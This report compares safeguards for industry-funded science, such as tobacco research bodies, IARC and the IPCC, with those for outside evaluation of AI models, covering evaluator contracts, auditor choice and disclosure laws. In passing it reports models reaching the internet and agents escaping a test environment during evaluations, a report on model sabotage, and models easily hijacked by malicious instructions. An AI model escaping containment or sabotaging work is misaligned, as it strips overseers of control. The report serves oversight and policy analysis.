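The tobacco industry's research council and the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World also claimed to be independent, and on paper all three organisations had some separation between funding and science. Philip Morris International launched the foundation in 2017 and pledged nearly a billion dollars to it. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) examined more than 700 items about the foundation's first four years.

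| | Health Effects Institute | Tobacco research council | Foundation for a Smoke-Free World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the people in charge? | Sponsors approve the board but can't sit on it; the board appoints the scientific committees | The cigarette companies, advised by Hill & Knowlton | Its own board, with no outside oversight at its founding |
| Who sets the questions? | A research committee, after hearing from sponsors and others | Scientific advisers for ordinary grants, company lawyers for special projects | The foundation, within limits set by the funding agreement |
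| Who controls publication? | The institute publishes all results with a separate committee's critique | Ordinary grant holders could publish; other researchers had less freedom | The foundation and its grantees |
| Who can withdraw the money? | The government or the carmakers, when they renew funding every five years | The cigarette companies | Philip Morris International |

Carmakers have some influence over the Health Effects Institute. Sponsors advise on its priorities, and their employees may sit on some advisory committees. But those committees have no part in choosing, overseeing or reviewing studies. According to the institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025), outside auditors also check ongoing studies that are likely to affect regulation.

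The tobacco council's ordinary grants looked respectable, and its advisers included real scientists, but this did little to protect Freddy Homburger in the 1970s when his results were unwelcome. He had exposed hamsters to cigarette smoke and found cancers of the larynx. He later said that the council had pressed him to tone down his paper and threatened to end his funding.

The foundation's original agreement with its funder, Philip Morris International, made the funding conditional on research into "tobacco harm reduction", which mostly means moving smokers to products such as e-cigarettes and heated tobacco, some of which the company sells. The agreement described the foundation as "free from influence" by the company. In 2020 the foundation and the company changed this to "free from improper influence" and added that they could exchange information. The change left the foundation to decide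 which influence was proper, though the new wording may only have described ordinary contact between a charity and its donor.

Legg and colleagues also found that the foundation could get around safeguards aimed at tobacco companies. The 1998 settlement had closed the research council and two other industry bodies, and a later court order barred American tobacco companies from recreating them. Neither applied to Philip Morris International, which is a separate company. Some journals refuse tobacco industry money, but their editors may not recognise it after it has passed through a foundation and then a second organisation. In 2020 *Drugs and Alcohol Today* published nine papers by the foundation's staff and grantees in a special issue. Both the editor-in-chief and the guest editor had undeclared financial links to the foundation, and the publisher later attached a warning to all nine papers.

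The comparison is weakened because Legg and Gilmore had helped write the catalogue of corporate tactics they used. They also did not look for the same tactics in the work of an independent charity, which may also favour research that fits its mission and criticise its opponents. They say they make no claim about anyone's intent, and they take no position on whether e-cigarettes help smokers. The funding agreement is better evidence than the matching tactics because it shows what the company paid for. The company made a final payment in 2023, and the foundation has since changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking.

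The foundation also compared itself with bodies funded by payments that tobacco companies must make by law, but a company can't stop those payments because it dislikes the results. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* (Fabbri, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2025) mentions such levies as a long-term way to fund independent research. California has funded such research with part of its cigarette tax since 1989. A levy doesn't settle who chooses the researchers, and legislators under industry pressure can divert the money.

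### Expert panels under attack

A company gains much less from getting one misleading paper published if officials rely on a panel that reads all the evidence. This is the main way large scientific assessments protect against the selective sharing of results in Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner's simulation.

The IPCC allows industry scientists to help write its reports. Governments and other organisations nominate authors, who must declare their interests, and Haroon Kheshgi of ExxonMobil has been one of them. A single author has limited power to distort a report because authors must answer every review comment in writing, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers. Governments then approve the summary line by line. Oil-producing countries can use this step to weaken the wording, but they can't easily disown the summary afterwards.

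In 1996 the Global Climate Coalition, which represented oil, coal and car companies, accused the climate scientist Ben Santer of improperly removing doubts from a chapter of an IPCC report. Frederick Seitz, a founder of the Marshall Institute, repeated the charge in the *Wall Street Journal*. Santer had changed the chapter in response to comments from reviewers and governments, as the rules required, and the IPCC's leaders defended him. In its next report, in 2001, the IPCC reached a firmer conclusion about human influence on the climate. A document that emerged from a lawsuit years later showed that the coalition's advisers had told it in 1995 that the basic science of the greenhouse effect could not be denied.

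At IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, only experts without relevant conflicts of interest may help decide whether a substance causes cancer. Experts with a conflict can attend as "invited specialists", and companies can send observers, but neither group votes. The panel considers only publicly available evidence, so a company can't sway it with a study that nobody else can check.

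Monsanto's internal papers show that it had planned to "orchestrate outcry" when IARC classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015. Baur and colleagues list other measures, including a network of scientists to defend glyphosate and attack the agency. Some members of Congress threatened IARC's American funding, but it kept the classification. An EPA advisory panel on glyphosate was easier to influence. According to Baur and colleagues, industry challenged two of its members, and one lost their place.

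IARC's survival doesn't prove that it was right. The rules that protected its panel from pressure also led it to ignore some relevant evidence. Aaron Blair, who chaired the glyphosate meeting, knew of unpublished data from a large study of farm workers that showed no clear link with cancer. The rule against unpublished evidence kept those data out, and Blair later testified that they would have weakened the case against glyphosate. Christopher Portier, one of the invited specialists, later worked for lawyers suing Monsanto. IARC also assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, not how likely it is to do so at normal exposures, which partly explains why other agencies reached more reassuring conclusions.

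### Keeping the industry out

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, in force since 2005, requires governments that join to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Guidelines adopted in 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when necessary, to do so openly, and to refuse partnerships with them. These limits make it harder for a company to present itself as a helpful source of evidence.

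The treaty has given officials a reason to refuse meetings and money, but compliance is uneven. The guidelines aren't binding, and the treaty has no court to punish governments that ignore them. An index of tobacco industry interference covered 90 countries in 2023, and more countries' scores had worsened than improved. Tobacco control groups compile the index and have a stake in the subject, so the scores are better for comparing countries than for proving what influence achieved.

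Restricting officials' contact with industry can have limited effect. In 2010 the Philippines told officials to avoid unnecessary contact with tobacco companies, but in 2022 it adopted a vaping law that its health department had asked the president to veto. Legislators may have had their own reasons for supporting the law, but the restrictions did little to help the department stop it.

Excluding manufacturers suits tobacco because governments want people to stop using the product, and officials can do without the companies' advice. Officials can't regulate medicines or cars so easily without help from the companies that make them. Shutting those companies out would remove honest objections along with manufactured ones, and a government might not learn of a practical problem until a rule had taken effect.

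### Declaring interests

Declarations of interest, which are meant to warn readers about hidden funding, are the easiest safeguard to adopt but have the weakest evidence behind them. Baur and colleagues call full disclosure a critical first step but say it is still frequently lacking. Undeclared ties in social media research suggest that journals rarely check the declarations.

Even complete declarations of interest may not make readers sceptical enough. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported an experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. When advisers earned more if the guess was too high, they suggested about $20 on average. When they also had to reveal this incentive, they suggested about $24. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the increase. They guessed about $18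 on average when the adviser revealed the incentive and about $17 when the adviser kept it secret. Some advisers may have exaggerated because they expected listeners to discount what they said, or because the disclosure eased their conscience.

Disclosing conflicts of interest may not help even expert reviewers judge research. In a trial published in the *BMJ* in 2019, a medical journal told some of its reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest and withheld the information from others. Across 1,480 papers, disclosure made no measurable difference to the reviewers' ratings. Disclosure can also make readers too skeptical. In a 2012 experiment, doctors who read invented summaries of drug trials had less confidence in those described as industry-funded, even when the methods were equally rigorous.

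Training might help researchers recognise problems before they accept money. Fabbri and colleagues gave a two-and-a-half-hour course to 20 staff and research students at one British university. Participants scored higher on knowledge afterwards and were still more confident three months later. But they had volunteered, most worked on health, and the study had no comparison group. One participant said that the course mainly reinforced the norms of a field that already regarded corporate funding as highly unethical.

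A declaration of interests is most useful when someone can act on it. IARC can take away a conflicted expert's vote, and the Health Effects Institute can pass over an applicant, but a reader who sees only a line at the end of a paper can do neither. At the National Academies workshop, the cardiologist Adrian Hernandez argued that institutions must assess the interests people declare, plan how to manage them, and enforce the plan.

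### What the successful safeguards share

Every safeguard that worked well gave someone other than the company control of a particular decision. A judge chose which tobacco papers to release, the Health Effects Institute's experts chose who would reanalyse the Six Cities data, and IARC's panel chose how to classify glyphosate. These safeguards worked without proof of the company's motives. Where possible, the rules were also set before anyone knew the result, so an unwelcome result did not justify changing the analysts or the question.

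Avoiding industry money mattered less than not depending on a single company. The Health Effects Institute gets about half its core funding from carmakers and the other half from a government agency with different interests, and no single company can close it down. The foundation had more money but depended on one company. A claim of independence is more believable when an organisation has published results that its funders disliked and kept their support. The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) mentions a 2010 review that found strong evidence that traffic pollution makes children's asthma worse. The institute still lists Ford, General Motors and Toyota as sponsors.

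## Safeguards in AI evaluation today

Most of the safeguards that worked in other fields now have some counterpart in AI. Outside evaluators examine models before release, governments run testing institutes, and California, New York and the European Union have passed disclosure laws. But the best safeguards in other fields took certain decisions away from companies, and AI developers still make most of those decisions themselves. As of December 2026, they usually choose the tester and have a say in what the tester may publish.

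### What evaluators agree to

A developer could use its contract with an outside evaluator to withhold an unwelcome result. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the agreements its evaluators sign, which bar them from publishing until OpenAI approves the text in writing. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has let METR, Apollo Research and Irregular publish reports on its models. However, the excerpts don't limit its reasons for refusing. They also make the contract's terms confidential, so an evaluator might not be free to say that OpenAI had blocked its paper.

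The terms in one excerpt let evaluators write freely about the public version of a model. They must keep what they learn from other versions confidential for two years, or longer if it is a trade secret. If an evaluator found a danger that OpenAI fixed before release, the public might not hear about it until most people had moved on to a newer model.

OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. A fixed fee removes the most direct incentive to please the client, but evaluators who hope to be hired again still have a reason to do so.

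METR has negotiated better terms. It says the four companies covered in its early 2026 report could decide which of their non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. It can still require some redactions, and it supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

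| | OpenAI's published terms (2025) | METR's report on four companies (2026) | METR at Anthropic (from October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Early versions, some with fewer safeguards or with visible reasoning | Internal models with visible reasoning, and non-public evidence | Much like an employee's |
| Company's control over the text | Approves every publication | Approves use of its non-public evidence | Can redact some non-public information |
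| What the evaluator receives | Payment or free use of models, if it wants them | Free use of models | Free use of models, equipment and workspace |

A right to redact is less harmful when the evaluator can comment on how the company used it. METR (2026) reviewed the five passages Anthropic had removed from its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR found it fair that Anthropic had labelled four of them intellectual property, though it considered one of the four only commercially sensitive. It wanted a more precise label on the fifth, which Anthropic had removed for public safety. METR thought publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling readers much more about the risk. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but METR had less reason than Anthropic to hide anything.

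Evaluators also keep information confidential. METR's confidentiality policy (2026) sorts information into six levels and covers its funding and its relationships with developers, as well as their models. Even complete access has limits, because investigators can't always trust the logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR spent six days on site at OpenAI, unpaid, investigating the Hugging Face break-in and found that 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. Such spoofing matters because testers' logs are the best way to tell a weak test from a rigged one.

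Common standards are still limited. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, covers current jobs but not recent or future ones. OpenAI has proposed that evaluators report the safeguards they tested, how they elicited the model's behaviour, what software they gave it and how much effort they allowed. This would make design bias easier to spot, although it is a developer's proposal for how others should report on developers. OpenAI also correctly warns that standard software can make a model look less capable than it is.

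### Who picks the auditor?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
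3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

In December, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX each agreed to set up their internal team and choose an outside auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They must have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The auditors may therefore be in place before the standards they are supposed to audit. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

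The AI company picks and pays the auditor, who reports to the company's board. None of the published commitments requires anyone to make the audit result public. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

Letting companies choose their auditors encourages them to shop around for approval. Suppose a developer's controls are so poor that each of five qualified auditors, judging independently, has a 30 per cent chance of approving them. If the developer can privately consult all five, the chance that at least one will approve is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent, even if none of them is corrupt. The same arithmetic applies when a company publishes only the best of many leaderboard scores.

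There is good evidence that auditors' independence matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In 2013 the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported on a two-year experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others would recheck some of their readings. They were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the way auditors were chosen. Rechecking a pollution reading is also much easier than rechecking a judgement about whether a model might deceive its users.

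Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but under rules that the accord lacks. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred accounting firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and set up a board to inspect the firms. Gyges argues that under accountants' rules, METR's staff would probably have to step aside because of their friendships at Anthropic. The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic lists among its evaluators, is a clearer problem. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to sell Claude to large organisations. This gives Accenture a stake in Claude's reputation, even though it is far too big to depend on Anthropic and so may well pass Anthropic's own test of independence.

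Critics of the accord can have a stake too. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would presumably gain if companies had to use accredited auditors. The article discloses this, and the question is a good one despite Desai's interest in the answer.

### Government institutes and the international report

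A public institute may need developers' cooperation even if it doesn't need their money. Neither the UK AI Security Institute nor its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began with a legal power to demand unreleased models. Both rely on voluntary agreements, and outsiders can rarely see what those agreements let the institutes publish. When the British institute reported its first results in May 2024, it identified five models only by colour.

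Outside evaluators have more freedom with models that anyone can obtain. In September 2025, CAISI published a critical evaluation of models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation found them less capable than American models and much easier to hijack with malicious instructions. Because the models' weights are public, CAISI could run and publish these tests without DeepSeek's help. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, so it had a reason to find fault with a Chinese rival. It is unclear whether CAISI would publish an equally blunt report on an unreleased American model, which matters to anyone who suspects a developer of testing itself too gently.

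The American government has since gained more access to such models under a framework for reviewing them. In August 2026 officials went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling", Fortune (2026) reported. The framework is voluntary, but the government can press companies in other ways. In June it had effectively taken two Anthropic models off the market through export controls, then worked with the company on their security before they returned. On 9 September the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release the framework. Secrecy may protect details that attackers could use, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the reviewers hold every company to the same standard.

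The International AI Safety Report works more like the IPCC. Governments backed it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and its second main edition came out in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An advisory panel with members from more than 30 countries and several international bodies comments on drafts, but the writers have the final say. This means a government can't block a sentence it dislikes, but it also makes the choice of chair and writers more important. Bengio has warned publicly of catastrophic risks, so it is reasonable for readers worried about manufactured alarm to check whether the report represents sceptics fairly.

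Companies comment on drafts too. The first full edition, in 2025, listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft among its reviewers. Unlike the IPCC, the organisers didn't publish the comments and replies, so readers can't see what the companies asked for or whether they got it. Publishing them would take little work and would protect honest reviewers from suspicion.

### What the law requires

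Disclosure laws can reach results that a company would rather withhold, and they don't require anyone to prove a motive.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible from August 2026 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
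| False statements | Banned, except for reasonable ones made in good faith | Banned | Fines for misleading the European Commission |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees who work on serious risks | Leaves them to general labour law | The EU's general whistleblower law applies |

Under SB 53, large developers must publish the framework they use to manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but they do not have to hire any. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits.

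SB 53's most useful provision may be its rule on redactions. A developer may redact trade secrets or security details, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why. The tobacco companies' papers were valuable because they survived, and under this rule a lawyer or regulator who suspects a developer of hiding a result could at least find the original.

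The ban on false statements prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk from its models, which would cover exaggerating the danger to impress investors as well as denying it. But the exception for good faith is wide. For example, a prosecution over Anthropic's statement that AI had "not yet" doubled the company's pace of work would probably fail, because that was also its private best guess. The ban also doesn't bind campaigners, investors or trade associations. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size.

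SB 53's whistleblower rules protect covered employees who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but they don't cover reports to outside evaluators. An employee who told METR about a suppressed test would have to look for protection in other laws, even though METR might understand the problem better than a prosecutor would. OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed makes this gap a practical concern, whoever is right about the dismissals.

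European developers' reports go mostly to the Commission's AI Office, not to the public. A developer that signs the code of practice promises to have independent outside evaluators help assess its most advanced models, but may skip this if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if it searches and can't find anyone qualified. The AI Office can ask for more information and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The fine is a stronger threat than California's, if the office has the staff and political support to impose it.

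The Federal Trade Commission has gone further by demanding documents. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for material on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, as part of an inquiry into possible violations of consumer protection law. According to Axios, it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. The agency is using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. The inquiry is the closest AI equivalent to the lawsuits that made the tobacco industry's files public, and it has come much sooner. But the agency generally keeps what it collects confidential while it investigates, and the public may see little unless a case reaches court. Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could be costly and could force changes to its models. The subpoenas are not a finding that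 anyone lied, and the White House has quarrelled with Anthropic before.

### Protecting testers and declaring interests

Researchers who work without a developer's invitation risk losing their accounts, because tests that reveal dangerous behaviour often look like misuse. Stanford HAI reviewed seven AI companies' policies and found that their limits on access and use could stop outsiders from discovering safety problems. Some of the same researchers had proposed a "safe harbour" in 2024, meaning a promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and report problems responsibly. Signatories to the European code give some independent evaluators free access and promise, within limits, not to retaliate against them for publishing, but this covers only evaluators whom the developer accepts. If every company promised to leave careful critics alone, it would be harder to use account bans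 as a quieter version of Syngenta's campaign against Hayes.

Declarations of interest have improved in places. RAND's *AI Security Priorities* lists its authors' interests and explains where they might have affected the study. Employees of Irregular helped to design the interviews and the workshop, and two of them own shares in the company. Another author co-founded a start-up that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. The experts consulted then rated specifications for testing AI security with simulated attacks as the second most cost-effective idea, and Irregular sells such tests. More than 20 leaders and experts contributed to the study, so the result may simply reflect their views.

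RAND also gave its peer reviewers the full declaration before they read the paper. It asked them whether the method could have favoured the authors' companies and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. RAND justified this by citing research that such disclosure makes reviewers more careful, which is hard to reconcile with the *BMJ* trial. But asking reviewers specific questions is more promising than giving them only the information, as the trial did, though nobody seems to have tested it.

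RAND's declaration relies on its authors to decide which interests are relevant, whereas the checklist in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* lists each kind of tie, including free access to models. According to GajShield, attackers who stole one of METR's keys used credits that the developer had supplied for free and that METR estimated would otherwise have cost about $600,000. A researcher given even a tenth of that would have something to lose by annoying the developer, but many journals' disclosure forms don't cover free access.

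### Nobody counts the tests

None of these laws, contracts or pledges requires a developer to announce a test before running it, or to publish how many tests it started. There also seems to be no public register of AI evaluations like the one for medical trials. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents that developers report, but the summary won't count tests. So if a company describes eight tests of a model's biological knowledge, outsiders can't tell whether it ran more.

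A register would be harder to design for AI than for medicine. Developers run automated tests on model after model during training, and a list of them all would be useless. Registering only tests that bear on a decision to release a model would make more sense, with the measure and the threshold for concern fixed in advance. To keep the test questions secret, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each plan, a short code that doesn't disclose the text but changes if anyone alters a word of it. The public would see the number of plans and their dates, and an auditor could later read the plans and check what happened to each one.

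Registering tests in advance would block the selective publication of results, but a company could still run an informal trial first and register only the tests it expected to pass. An auditor with access to records of computing use could look for unregistered tests. The only way to find out about a test the company never ran would be to ask employees what they had proposed.

### Objections to stronger rules

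Some recent evidence supports the security objection. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside evaluations of their hacking skills, including one by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers were using models with reduced safeguards, which is the kind of access evaluators ask for. METR has also had security problems, though it believes the intruders reached nothing sensitive. Giving more people access will mean more accidents. But OpenAI's own agents escaped from a test environment that OpenAI ran, so keeping outsiders away wouldn't make testing safe. These incidents are a better argument for stricter test environments everywhere than for restricting access.

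Engineers have partly answered the objection about trade secrets. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in which neither side saw the other's secrets:

1. AVERI and Google both approved the code that would run the test. The hardware provided proof that it was running that code and nothing else.
2. Encrypted test questions and the encrypted weights of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite entered a sealed part of Google's computer system.
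3. The model answered the questions there, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

Google kept its model private and had no chance to train on the questions, which people had worried OpenAI could do with FrontierMath. But the test used a small model and a prepared set of questions. It would be much harder to run a whole investigation in a sealed environment, because that includes interviews, internal messages and tests that evaluators devise as they go, so companies and evaluators will have to keep arguing about redactions in those cases.

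Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers than for evaluators, because SB 53's heaviest duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but most evaluators have far less, and those without rich donors may have to take the developers' money.

Independent auditing is limited more by a shortage of expertise than by a shortage of money. Six companies must find auditors by the end of December, and many of the people who know how to test these systems work for those companies or used to. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Requiring independent audits could therefore produce a rush of superficial ones that reassure people but provide little information.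 Strict rules about past employment would shrink the pool of auditors further. One compromise is to let former employees advise but not decide, as IARC does with its invited specialists. Another is to let a public body assign the auditors, as in Gujarat, so that companies can't pick the most lenient of the few available.
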